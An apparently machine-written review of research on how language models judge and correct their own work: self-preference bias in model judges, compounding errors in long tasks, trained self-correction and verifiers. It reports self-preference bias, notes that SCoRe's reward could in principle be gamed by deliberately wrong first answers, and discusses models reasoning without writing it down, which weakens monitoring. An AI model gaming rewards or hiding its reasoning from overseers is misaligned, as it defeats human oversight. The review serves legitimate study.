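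Models can favor their own output even when the criteria are precise. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, asked models to judge whether programs would pass particular tests. GPT-5 wrongly passed its own failing programs about 20 times as often as failing programs from unrelated models, although 97% of its verdicts were right overall. On simpler criteria, such as whether a text avoids commas, most of the 12 models showed little or no clear bias.

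Models sometimes seem to favour their own answers only because they have difficulty judging. A model that can't solve a problem may also be unable to tell a good answer from a bad one, whoever wrote it. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) therefore compared a judge's support for its own inferior answer with its support for another model's inferior answer to the same question. On one set of open-ended questions, Llama 3.1 8B gave its own inferior answers an average 39.1% chance of being the better one, but this was only 6.8 percentage points more than it gave other models' inferior answers. About half of the earlier findings the researchers re-examined remained statistically significant.

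Much newer models still prefer their own answers. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answer 620 questions from doctors and then rank all eight answers with the models' names hidden. Every model ranked its own answers higher than the other seven models did, by an average of 1.22 positions. The difference was 2.94 positions for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.97 for Claude Opus 5. Revealing the names reduced the average slightly. The physicians' review of the answers is incomplete, so it is not yet clear how often the models ranked their own answers too high and how often the other models ranked them too low.

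## Long tasks in which earlier mistakes stay in view

In a long task, a model's context can contain dozens of its own earlier answers, some of which may be wrong. A wrong answer spoils later results that depend on it, and it may also make the model more likely to make new mistakes. Sinha and colleagues call this second effect self-conditioning and designed a task to measure it.

### A running sum

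The prompt gives the model a dictionary of 100 common five-letter words, each with a whole number from −99 to 99. In each turn, the user names a word, and the model adds that word's number to a running total and replies with only the total. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge, because the prompt contains every number and the user chooses every step.

Suppose "alarm" is 88, "coach" is −31 and "doubt" is −64. If the user names them in that order, one per turn, the correct running totals are 88, 57 and −7. If the model instead replies 67 in the second turn and 3 in the third, its third update is correct (67 − 64 = 3) even though the total is wrong. The third turn therefore counts as correct under turn accuracy, the share of runs with a correct update in a given turn. But the run counts as failed from the second turn on under task accuracy, which is the share of runs with no mistake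 so far.

Taken literally, these definitions count a turn as wrong even if it corrects an earlier mistake. A model that noticed its slip and replied −7 in the third turn would have the right total, but the turn would count as wrong because −7 is not 67 − 64. The experiment therefore measures how often models make new errors, but not how well they recover from them.

Sinha and colleagues first tested seven Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, without letting them write out their reasoning. All but the two smallest were almost perfect in the first turn. But even the best, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% task accuracy within 15 turns. A model with a constant 99% accuracy per turn would take 69 turns to fall that far.

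The models stayed almost perfectly accurate over long runs when they only had to look up numbers or only had to add two numbers. Accuracy slowly declined when the user supplied each number directly and the model had to keep a running total. The difficulty therefore seems to be keeping the running total, especially while also looking up numbers.

### Length or past errors

Turn accuracy could fall because the context gets longer or because it contains more mistakes. To separate these causes, the researchers replaced the model's earlier replies with ones containing a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. With an error-free history, any drop in accuracy between turn 1 and turn 100 is due to length. If accuracy drops further when the history contains errors, the extra drop is due to the errors, since the length is the same.

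Accuracy fell both as the task got longer and as the share of errors in the history rose. Larger models coped better with length, and three with over 200 billion parameters (Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B) were nearly perfect at turn 100 after an error-free history, but their accuracy still fell when the history contained more errors. Sinha and colleagues suggest a link with the way models learn from worked examples in a prompt, since a model that is good at continuing a pattern may also continue a pattern of mistakes. This differs from snowballing, where a model makes false claims that justify its earlier mistake, because a second wrong sum doesn't justify the first.

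In *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth*, Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026) found the same two effects in other long answers whose entries can all be checked by a program, such as matrix products. When they edited entries during generation, later accuracy depended more on errors across the whole answer than on errors in the entries just before. Kutomanov (2026), in *Degradation of Language Models under Controlled Load*, summarises their result as showing that only about half of the later entries are right when 15% of the earlier ones are wrong.

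### Reasoning models

With thinking mode on, the Qwen3 models no longer self-conditioned. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong.

Sinha and colleagues offer two explanations. Reinforcement learning may have taught the models to aim for the correct answer instead of the most likely continuation. The software also deleted the thinking from earlier turns, which may have led the models to treat each new turn more independently. In the thoughts the researchers inspected, the models did not refer to their earlier answers.

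The models therefore avoided the influence of their past errors, which is different from finding and correcting them. Presumably they could do so because the user's messages still listed every word, which let them recompute the whole sum. A model can't do this if an earlier answer is the only record of a result.

The experiment can't show which explanation is right. Gemma 3 models still self-conditioned when prompted to reason step by step, but they differed from the Qwen3 thinking models in both their reinforcement learning and what stayed in the history. Their earlier reasoning was kept there because they stopped reasoning without it, so the result can't be attributed to reinforcement learning alone.

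An error about the problem they are working on can also mislead reasoning models. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 reasoning models hard problems, either alone or with wrong solutions written by strong open models. They told the models to check each solution before writing their own. The table shows accuracy on 13 problems from the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition.

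| Model | No earlier solution | One wrong solution | Two wrong solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 94.2% | 90.4% | 92.3% |
| GPT-5 | 87.5% | 81.7% | 82.7% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 66.8% | 55.3% | 40.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 54.8% | 31.3% | 31.3% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 51.9% | 18.8% | 20.7% |

The strongest models lost only a few points of accuracy, but Qwen3-32B lost over 23, even though thinking had protected its model family in the running-sum task. Telling open models that the solution was wrong did not restore their accuracy. Cheng and colleagues also tested models on a puzzle that involves combining four numbers to make 24. When the models saw a wrong solution, their new attempts were closer to it in structure than attempts made without seeing it, even when they were warned that it was wrong.

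### Hiding the history

One possible remedy for the harm done by old mistakes is to remove them from view. When Sinha and colleagues kept only the most recent turns in Gemma 3 12B's context, the model stayed accurate for longer the fewer turns they kept. This works in the running-sum task because the next step needs nothing from the history except the latest total. If that total is already wrong, a short history carries the error forward just as a long one would.

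Instructing models at each turn to check their last total, and to add up the whole list again if necessary, did not fix self-conditioning. It helped Gemma 3 in the early turns, but the extra text filled its context window sooner, and accuracy then collapsed. The Qwen3 thinking models barely improved and sometimes made arithmetic errors while rechecking.

Outside such simple tasks, a model's earlier replies can help as well as hurt. *Hy-MultiTurn* (2026) tested 17 models on long dialogues. In one type of dialogue, removing the model's own replies raised the average score from 61.3 to 75.1, and replacing them with GPT-5.5's raised it to 75.4. In another type, which depends on remembering easily overlooked details, removing the replies lowered the score from 44.3 to 41.2.

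Pai and Xian (2026), in *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, found a case in which a model needs its earlier reasoning. They had gpt-oss-120B compute MD5, a kind of digital fingerprint, through 196 dependent tool calls. The tools did the arithmetic, and the model had to carry four large numbers from call to call. With its earlier reasoning in the context, the model produced a fingerprint in 34 runs, 21 of them correctly, and never produced one in another 71. The success rate fell sharply when the software removed the reasoning. Moving the same text into the model's visible replies didn't help, and those runs usually failed within the first 24 calls.

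*Self-Improving Long-Horizon Reasoning by Learning Summaries from Local Continuations* (2026) proposes a compromise in which the model summarizes its earlier work and continues from the summary. Any wrong value in the summary would still carry into later steps.

### Losing count and misreading the current record

A running total can be wrong because the model mishandled the latest item or because it lost the value it was carrying. Serval (2026) scored these failures separately in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*. Qwen3-8B, with thinking off, processed a ledger of 400 records, one per message. For each record, it had to write how many records it had seen so far, copy a code in capitals and add two numbers. If the code had appeared before, it had to report a duplicate instead. All its replies stayed in the context.

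In 8,000 steps across 20 runs, the model never got the count wrong. It made mistakes in the code or the sum in about 0.7% of the records where it had to write them. Mistakes about duplicates rose from 0.19% per step in the first half to 1.1% in the second. In some of these, the model failed to recognize a code it had last seen 150 or more records earlier, and in others it took a new code for an old one. The rise remained when Serval counted only steps with no mistake of any kind in the history. Self-conditioning therefore can't be the whole explanation, though this check rests on only five late errors.

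Serval then put a block of irrelevant text before each record. The count went wrong at some point in all 20 runs, and 68% of all counts were wrong, while mistakes in the code or sum stayed at about 0.7%. A single accuracy score would have combined the frequent counting errors with the rare errors in local work.

To see whether the model would correct a wrong count, Serval removed the irrelevant text and, at around step 100, raised one count in the history by ten. In all 20 runs, the model continued from the wrong number, adding one each time. These updates would have counted as correct under a score like turn accuracy, even though the error persisted. But when every later message began with a reminder of the last correct count, the model returned to the right number within two steps in all 20 runs.

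Reminders also helped when the irrelevant text came before every record. The table covers 20 runs of 200 steps in each condition.

| Text before each record | Runs with a wrong count | Share of counts that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant block | 15 | 37% |
| Block and exact reminder | 0 | 0% |
| Block and neutral text as long as the reminder | 19 | 43% |
| Block, with one reminder after the first error | 15 | 21% |

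A single reminder did not reliably correct the count. Of the 15 runs that received one, eight returned to the right count for at least five steps, but four of those eight later got it wrong again. The old wrong counts were still in the context and could lead the model back into error.

The reminders came from a program that always had the right count, and a system doing real work may not have such a program. Adding one to a count is also an unusually easy update, and Serval warns against extending the result to harder arithmetic or to models with thinking turned on.

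Kutomanov separated errors in a similar way by asking seven models to copy meaningless text while replacing certain words. A model could lose its place, make the wrong replacement, or change a word it should have left alone. Raising the share of words to replace from the lowest level to the highest multiplied the odds of losing the place by at least 100 in every model. A model that makes more errors under load may therefore be applying the correct rules to the wrong line.

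### How many steps models can execute

Sinha and colleagues also gave models many words in a single turn and measured the longest list each model could add up with at least 80% accuracy. Without written reasoning, even the 670-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3 managed no more than six words. Among the reasoning models of 2025, GPT-5 reached 2,176 steps, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. GPT-5's result corresponds to about one error per 10,000 steps under the compounding formula.

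Later studies use different tasks, so their results don't continue this series. In *When Context Changes*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) gave models logs of 2,048 operations that could move items among 16 slots, then asked which item was now in a particular slot. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 9 of 40 questions correctly. Claude Opus 4.8 answered 18 correctly and 13 incorrectly, and ran out of output space on the other nine. Both models answered all 40 correctly when the prompt stated the final contents of the slots.

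This task is less forgiving than a sum because the order of the moves matters, and a single missed move in the log can make the model track the wrong item for the rest of the task. An outside record helped, as in Serval's ledger. In a pilot with four logs, Sol went from no right answers to four when Guo and colleagues inserted the correct slot contents before the last 512 operations.

Even on a task as simple as counting, models fail beyond a certain length. Dai and Fan (2026), in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, showed 205 models strings of identical items and measured the length up to which each usually gave the exact number. The median was 50 items, Claude Fable 5 reached 317, and the best model reached 627. Turning reasoning on left the median unchanged. Dai and Fan argue that written notes help only when the model can tie them to a place in the text, which identical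 items don't allow. In a running-sum task, each total belongs to a particular word. Three models handled tasks whose values they could record this way at up to several times the length at which they lost count.

### Agents on realistic tasks

An agent's context fills up with its own commands and their results, so self-conditioning could affect agents too. Sinha and colleagues examined annotated failures from three agent benchmarks for cases where the agent kept repeating earlier mistakes until the run failed. They estimate that this happened in roughly 20% of the failures on GAIA (questions for a general assistant), 33% on WebShop (simulated shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks described in text). These estimates rely on manual judgement, and an agent might repeat an action because it can't find a better one. Testing whether the earlier mistakes caused the repetition would require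 rewriting the agent's history, as was done with the running sum.

Newer agents may repeat themselves less. On software reconstruction tasks in *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026), 28% of GPT-6 Astra's commands in the first 40 steps repeated an earlier one, compared with 50% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Repeating a command is not always a mistake, since programmers also rerun tests after each change.

Success still falls as tasks get longer. In *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20–24% of computer tasks lasting under 45 minutes, but no model completed more than 10% of those lasting 137 to 163 minutes. Earlier errors may not be the cause of this decline, because longer tasks may also be harder at each step.

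*Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?* (2026) measures how often agents pass each segment of a task. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed an average of 88% of the segments it reached, and GLM-5.3-Flash passed 74%. Over six segments, these rates compound to 47% of runs passing every segment for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 16% for GLM-5.3-Flash. But the per-segment rates include only runs that had passed every earlier segment, so they don't measure how an agent performs after a mistake.

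## Models trained to check and revise their reasoning

Prompting a model to review its work can only draw on checking habits it already has. Developers can also train those habits, usually by reinforcement learning. The model attempts many problems, a program scores each attempt, and the training software adjusts the model to make high-scoring text more likely. Even if the score depends only on the final answer, this training can teach a model to find and correct its mistakes.

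### How a reward for the answer can reward a correction

Suppose a model makes 16 attempts at a problem and four are right. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used training method, the software compares each attempt's reward r with the rewards of the whole group:

advantage = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

If a quarter of the attempts are right, and the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right attempt then has an advantage of 1.73, and each wrong attempt has one of −0.58. Training raises the probability of every token in the right attempts and lowers it in the wrong ones.

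If an attempt that reaches the right answer contains "145 − 35 = 120, no, that should be 110", training makes that correction more likely. Attempts with uncorrected errors mostly reach wrong answers, so over many problems the model learns to go back and correct its errors.

However, every token in a correct attempt gets the same advantage, so training also reinforces any mistakes the model made before correcting them, and any needless rechecking of correct steps. If all 16 attempts are right, or all are wrong, they all score the same and the model learns nothing from the problem.

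### SCoRe

A model can also earn the reward by getting the answer right the first time and never revising. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind ran into this problem in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*. They wanted Gemini models to improve their answers on a second attempt, after being told that there might be an error but not whether there was one.

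They first tried plain fine-tuning of Gemini 1.5 Flash on examples of corrections to problems from the MATH dataset. One method, called STaR, used the model's own successful corrections. The other paired a wrong answer with a right answer to the same problem. They also tried adding examples in which both attempts were right, to discourage needless changes. The table converts their results into the share of wrong answers fixed (g) and the share of right answers changed to wrong ones (f).

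| Training | Right at first | Right after revision | g | f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 9.7% | 30.0% |
| Successful corrections | 55.4% | 41.2% | 12.1% | 35.4% |
| Same, plus right-to-right examples | 53.6% | 54.0% | 5.6% | 4.1% |
| Wrong and right answers paired | 52.4% | 54.2% | 11.3% | 6.9% |
| Same, plus right-to-right examples | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0% | 0% |
| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 14.5% | 2.3% |

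Kumar and colleagues give two reasons why fine-tuning did so little. First, the mistakes in the examples came from the model before training, and a trained model makes different ones. In a parallel experiment on programming, training on the paired examples raised a Gemini model's success at repairing another model's faulty programs from 47.3% to 59.8%, but when the model revised its own programs, its accuracy fell from 56.1% to 54.3%.

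The second reason is that the model learned not to change its answers. In the fifth row of the table, no answer went from wrong to right or from right to wrong. Ordinary reinforcement learning over two attempts had much the same result, because repeating a good first answer receives as much reward on the training problems as correcting a wrong one.

Kumar and colleagues designed SCoRe (Self-Correction via Reinforcement Learning) to make that shortcut less attractive. In the first stage, they rewarded only the second attempt and penalised the model if its first attempts drifted away from those of the original model. The first attempts therefore stayed about as flawed as before, and the model could earn more only by revising them. In the second stage, they rewarded both attempts and added a bonus to the second:

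bonus = α(r₂ − r₁)

Here r₁ and r₂ are the rewards for the two attempts, and α is a positive constant, ideally above 1. The model receives an extra α for changing a wrong answer to a right one and loses α for changing a right answer to a wrong one.

In one example, the trained model had to find the remainder when (n + 2)(n + 4)(n + 6) is divided by 7, given that n leaves a remainder of 2. It correctly reduced this to 4 × 6 × 8 = 192, but then incorrectly wrote that 192 leaves a remainder of 1. On the second attempt, it replaced the 8 with 1, the remainder when 8 is divided by 7. This gave a product of 24 and the right answer, 3.

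When α is above 1, the bonus gives a wrong answer followed by a right one a total reward of 1 + α, which is more than the 2 given for two right answers. A model could in principle increase its reward by getting the first answer wrong on purpose. That doesn't seem to have happened on MATH, where first-attempt accuracy rose.

The paper's headline figure is a gain of 15.6 percentage points in self-correction on MATH, from losing 11.2 points on revision to gaining 4.4. Of that gain, 14.4 points come from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones, and only 1.2 from fixing more wrong answers. A fairer comparison may be with a model that the researchers trained on single attempts, which got 61.8% right without revision. SCoRe got 64.4% right with two attempts, a difference of 2.6 points, or 13 of the 500 test problems.

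SCoRe improved the model's ability to fix errors more on programming. The share of faulty programs that the model fixed rose from 17% to 32%, and accuracy after revision rose from 56.7% to 64.6%. Combining SCoRe's revisions with majority voting also worked better than majority voting alone, which had beaten prompted review in Huang and colleagues' tests. With 32 solutions per problem, voting over 32 independent answers raised accuracy by 7.4 points, while voting over 16 answers, each revised once, raised it by 10.5.

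### DeepSeek-R1 and the "aha moment"

SCoRe still relied on a second prompt to start the revision. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, without such a prompt, using GRPO on a base model that had not been fine-tuned. DeepSeek rewarded the model for a correct final answer and for keeping its reasoning in a separate marked section, but not specifically for checking or correcting its work.

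During training, the model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and majority voting raised it to 86.7%. Its reasoning grew steadily longer. At one point, the word "wait" suddenly became more common in passages where the model reconsidered its work, which DeepSeek called an "aha moment".

This behavior became famous through the model's attempt to solve the equation √(a − √(a + x)) = x. The model squares both sides twice and gets a fourth-degree equation. It then writes, "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here," and starts again from the original equation.

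This excerpt is a less clear example of self-correction than its reputation suggests. The algebra printed before the pause is correct, and the lines after it repeat the same squaring. DeepSeek left out some lines in between, which may have contained a mistake, but the printed excerpt shows the model rechecking its work without correcting anything.

A model could also become more accurate by making fewer slips, trying more approaches or simply writing out more of the calculation, so the rise in accuracy doesn't establish that it is correcting its errors either. Finding out how much of the visible revision is real correction requires examining what happens when the model revises its reasoning.

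### Whether changes of mind help

d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, trained three small models with GRPO and sampled their reasoning at regular points during training. The tasks were cryptic crossword clues, mathematics problems and Rush Hour, a puzzle about freeing a car from a crowded grid. GPT-4o judged whether the model had dropped one strategy for a different one partway through.

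Such changes of strategy were rare, appearing in about 6.3% of all solutions, and were associated with lower accuracy. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, the model studied most, 2.6% of solutions with a change of strategy were correct, compared with 16.4% of those without.

This contrast is misleading because it pools the three tasks. About five in six of the changes occurred in Rush Hour puzzles, which the model almost never solved with or without a change. On mathematics, accuracy was 14.4% with a change and 32.7% without. On crosswords, accuracy was higher with a change (20.1% versus 9.6%), but the difference was not significant once the researchers controlled for the clue.

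Models presumably also change strategy more often on harder problems. When d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro compared attempts at the same mathematics problem, the disadvantage of attempts that changed strategy shrank from 18 points to about 8. The remaining gap doesn't show that changing strategy does harm, because a model has more reason to change when it has already gone wrong. Its solution may then be worse than average even if the change improved it. Measuring the effect would require stopping the model from changing strategy and seeing how the same attempt turned out.

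The researchers ran the opposite experiment by telling the model to reconsider after it had answered. On mathematics, accuracy rose from 32.2% to 40.6%. The second pass corrected 23.3% of wrong answers and made 22.8% of right ones wrong, so it helped mainly because most first answers were wrong. At those rates, it would stop helping once about 51% of first answers were right.

These results provide little evidence about strong reasoning models. Training had raised Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy on mathematics only from 31% to 35%, so the model may never have learned to revise well. The paper also reports a test of DeepSeek-R1, but it gives the share of solutions in which the model changed strategy as 4.96% in one place and at most 0.25% in another.

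### Contradiction and doubt

*Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (Kim, Luo and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between reactive and proactive correction. A correction is reactive when an impossible result prompts it, such as 65.5 passengers in the train problem. It is proactive when the wrong result looks plausible, such as 70 passengers, and the model rechecks it only because it is uncertain.

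One study used GPT-5 to find solutions in which a model made an error, corrected it and reached the right answer. Six models without reasoning training each produced between 10 and 44 such solutions, fewer than 1% of the 4,800 each model wrote. Most of these corrections followed a visible contradiction, and two of the models made no proactive corrections, which begin with doubt alone. Four reasoning models, from the Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 families, each produced between 622 and 755 self-corrected solutions, of which 22% to 35% were proactive.

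Reasoning models correct themselves far more often, and changes of strategy are associated with lower accuracy. These findings are compatible because Kim and colleagues counted only successful corrections, while d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro counted every change of strategy, including unsuccessful ones.

The doubts were not very accurate. On average, only 24.4% of the rechecks that began with doubt alone occurred in solutions that had gone wrong, ranging from 15.8% for Qwen3-14B to 37.3% for the smallest DeepSeek model. At that precision, most of the doubt tags in Theron's experiment would have been harmful. But even inaccurate doubt can be useful if training has taught a model to keep the correct steps it rechecks. Kim and colleagues argue that a noisy signal is better than none, though the precision figures don't show how often the models abandoned correct work.

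They also cut off failed solutions by two Qwen3 base models at various points and inserted a phrase such as "Wait, is that correct?" before letting the model continue. Around 15% of the failed solutions then reached the right answer. Some also did so without the phrase, but almost none when the cut came 90% of the way through. As in Tsui's experiment with "Wait", all the original solutions were wrong, so the phrase could not turn a correct solution into a wrong one.

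### Errors that stay in the reasoning

Judging a model's ability to recover from errors by its visible corrections assumes that it states every correction it makes. Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, found many cases of silent correction, in which a model's written reasoning never corrected an error but its final answer was right.

They asked GPT-5 to write the start of a solution, make an arithmetic error at the first plausible step, and stop. They placed this text at the start of a reasoning model's thoughts and let the model continue. Three of the four models were smaller ones that DeepSeek had trained on R1's outputs, with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters (R1-8B, R1-14B and R1-32B below). The fourth was Qwen3-4B.

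In one problem, a woman's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats 3, bakes with 4, and sells the rest for $2 each. The inserted text contained the error 3 + 4 = 6. R1-32B continued from this error in its thoughts and concluded that she has 10 eggs left and earns $20. In its answer to the user, it then calculated 3 + 4 = 7, found 9 eggs left, and gave the correct $18, without mentioning the earlier figure.

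On GSM8K problems, the R1 models corrected the error silently in 55% to 78% of cases and openly in fewer than 6%. On MATH500, a set of 500 harder problems, they corrected silently in 41% to 59%. Qwen3-4B, by contrast, recovered within its thoughts in 42.7% of GSM8K cases and 81.9% of MATH500 cases, and corrected silently in 20.1% of the GSM8K cases.

### Recalculation as an explanation

Phan and colleagues suggest that the models detect the error internally. Two simpler explanations are that the models ignore their thoughts and solve the problem again while writing the answer, or that they remember answers to well-known test questions. The researchers tested these possibilities by changing the set-up. The table shows the share of GSM8K cases in which the thoughts were wrong but the final answer was right.

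| Model | Original set-up | Thoughts end at the error | Question hidden | Answer begins "Based on my thinking above," | New problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 20.1% | 80.5% | 12.1% | 12.2% | 48.7% |
| R1-8B | 55.1% | 67.3% | 41.4% | 31.6% | 68.5% |
| R1-14B | 77.4% | 77.6% | 62.0% | 55.3% | 71.2% |
| R1-32B | 74.0% | 80.1% | 66.8% | 62.6% | 71.6% |

The last column makes memory an unlikely explanation, since GPT-5 rewrote these problems with new numbers and settings. Hiding the question also shows that most of the R1 models' recoveries didn't depend on rereading it.

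But the thoughts still contained the numbers needed for the calculation. In the example with the question hidden, they list the 3 eggs the woman eats and the 4 she bakes with, then add them wrongly. A model that copies "3 + 4 =" into its answer will very likely write 7 next, without having detected the error. Beginning the answer with "Based on my thinking above," lowered the R1 models' recovery rates by 11 to 24 points, which also suggests that some of their success comes from departing from the thoughts.

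Phan and colleagues looked for further evidence inside the models. They averaged a model's activations while it wrote its answer, separately for runs that reached a right answer despite an inserted error and for ordinary runs with correct thoughts. They call the difference between the two averages the critique vector. When they mapped it onto the model's vocabulary, words such as "wait", "however" and "nope" ranked near the top.

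A classifier trained on these activations separated the two kinds of run almost perfectly. It might just have detected that the thoughts contained an inserted error, so the researchers also applied it to runs in which the model failed to recover. It labelled 64% to 68% of these as recoveries. Phan and colleagues regard that as close to chance, but the classifier hardly ever gave this label to ordinary runs, so much of what it detected must be the presence of the error. A second classifier, trained only on runs with inserted errors, separated recoveries from failures with an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.99 on GSM8K. That is better evidence for a signal tied to recovery, although these runs also differ in whether the answer being written is right.

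Adding the vector to the activations raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy on GSM8K problems with inserted errors from 77% to nearly 90%, and subtracting it lowered accuracy to just above 50%. Adding it also improved all four models' F1 at locating errors in ProcessBench by about two points. On ordinary MATH500 problems, however, it changed accuracy by only −0.2 to +1.4 points. The vector helped most with inserted errors, the type from which the researchers derived it.

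### Inserted errors and natural ones

Silent correction almost disappeared when the models made their own mistakes. In ordinary runs, at most 1.9% of all problems combined a wrong train of thought with a right final answer, though most of these runs had no error to correct. Of the trains of thought that were wrong, between 0% and 11% led to a right answer, depending on the model and the problems. R1-8B had the highest rate. On GSM8K, 17.5% of its trains of thought ended wrong, and it still gave the right answer after about one in nine of them.

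The gap is not surprising. A model that can add 3 and 4 will usually get the sum right when it writes it again, but if it has misunderstood the problem, it will probably misunderstand it again in the answer. Its own mistakes were also missed by any checking it did while thinking, and they occur mostly in problems it finds hard, whereas GPT-5 inserted an error into every problem, including the easy ones. Tsui found a similar gap in small models, and cautioned that inserted errors don't show how often a model fails to correct itself in ordinary use.

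### Training a model to judge its own answers

Training can reward checking directly instead of relying on reward for the final answer to teach it. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained three Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, to judge whether their own answers to mathematics problems were right. The models received no reward for solving the problems. Each training batch contained equal numbers of right and wrong answers, so a model couldn't score well by always giving the same verdict.

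For comparison, the researchers trained the same models in the usual way, to solve the problems. They also tried alternating between the two kinds of training.

| Model | Trained to solve | Trained to judge | Alternating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 20.2% | 21.7% | 22.7% |
| 3B | 28.5% | 29.5% | 29.4% |
| 7B | 38.9% | 38.4% | 40.3% |

These are average accuracies at solving problems from six sets, so a model trained only to judge solved about as many problems as one trained to solve them. The 7B model trained to judge used an average of 1,152 tokens per problem, about a quarter of the 4,458 used by the 7B model trained to solve.

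The usual training improved the smallest model only slightly, which makes this result less impressive. With majority voting on MATH500, the 1.5B model scored 52.2% untrained, 54.2% after training to solve and 55.2% after training to judge.

Training to judge solutions improved the smaller models' judgement. When they assessed solutions written by a different model, the 1.5B model's accuracy rose from 45.6% to 62.3% and the 3B model's from 59.8% to 65.7%. Training to solve problems left the 1.5B model's accuracy almost unchanged and lowered the 3B model's. The 7B model, however, judged almost as accurately after training to solve (68.8%) as after training to judge (69.5%). Chen and colleagues also report that models trained to judge were better at continuing from reasoning with inserted mistakes, though this again tests the easier kind of recovery.

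### Training corrections step by step

*Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) applies self-correction training to single steps. The method first trains a model to prefer a correct next step to an incorrect one, using an existing technique called Step-DPO. It then shows the model a partial solution whose latest step is wrong, and trains it to prefer a continuation that flags and fixes the error over one that builds on it. In a second version, GPT-4o adds an explanation of the error.

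Across seven models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, the full method raised accuracy by an average of 1.1 points on MATH and 0.7 on GSM8K, or by 1.4 and 0.9 points with explanations. Step-DPO alone raised accuracy by about 0.9 and 0.3 points, so the training in correction added roughly half a point or less on each set, even with explanations.

One of the paper's examples shows an error that such training can help with. A custodian needs 20 hours to clean a school and has five 8-hour days to do it. The untrained model divided 20 by 8, got 250% of the working day, noted that this was impossible, and repeated the same calculation without finding another approach. After training, the model made the same mistake but then calculated that the custodian had 40 hours in total, and answered 50%.

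Flagging more errors did not make the model more accurate. Llama 3.1 8B flagged 50% and 55% of its wrong steps after training with two earlier methods, but only 33% with the new method, or 36% with explanations. On MATH, it scored 51.0% and 51.7% with the new method and 48.5% and 48.7% with the earlier ones, compared with 50.4% without this training. The paper suggests that the earlier methods taught the model to follow a correction template instead of revising only real errors. The obvious way to check this would be to measure how often the model flagged correct steps, but the paper doesn't report that.

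### Counting corrections that nobody can see

Written reasoning may become a worse record of how models correct their errors as models improve. A reasoning model does some of its computation in its activations before each token, without writing it out. OpenAI tests how much a model can do this way by having it answer without writing any reasoning. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026), a paper by OpenAI researchers, reports that this ability improves as perplexity falls. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts unseen text, and reducing it is the main purpose of the first stage of training. Some changes to a model's architecture also improve the ability.

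Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could instead make models better at controlling what appears in their reasoning. Wang and colleagues studied both abilities because these make it harder to supervise a model by reading its reasoning. They expect the problem to grow as models become more capable.

*Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, collects further evidence of a strong link between perplexity and unwritten reasoning. It also mentions a report that GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer, which runs text through some of the same layers repeatedly and so allows more computation before each written word.

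Neither source measured error correction. But if a model can work out more without writing it down, it can probably also catch more mistakes silently, either before or after writing them. A newer model that writes "wait" less often than its predecessor might be making fewer mistakes, missing more of them, or correcting them without saying so. Researchers can't tell which from its written reasoning alone. They would need to know where the errors were and whether they affected the final answer, which is easy when they insert a wrong sum themselves but much harder when the model makes the mistake.

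## Separate verifiers for answers and steps

A system can also use a verifier, a second model that reads a problem and a proposed solution and estimates how likely the work is to be right. An answer verifier, or outcome reward model, gives one score to the whole solution. A step verifier, or process reward model, scores each step.

In best-of-N selection, the solver writes N solutions and a program keeps the one the verifier scores highest. A verifier can also check each step as the solver writes it, and the program deletes any rejected step and samples another from the same point. Or the verifier can write criticism that the solver uses to revise its solution. Selection and resampling have an advantage over revision because they never require the solver to contradict its own text, which models often fail to do.

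### Choosing the best of 100 solutions

Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) created GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, and trained answer verifiers on it in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*. They fine-tuned GPT-3 models to solve the problems, sampled 100 solutions to each training problem, and labelled each solution right or wrong by its final answer alone. A second model, the verifier, learned from these labels to predict whether a solution was right. For each test problem, they sampled 100 solutions from the solver and selected the one the verifier scored highest.

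A 6-billion-parameter solver with a verifier slightly outperformed a 175-billion-parameter solver without one, so adding the verifier improved performance about as much as a 30-fold increase in model size. This gain required plenty of training data, and the verifier did not help when there were few training problems.

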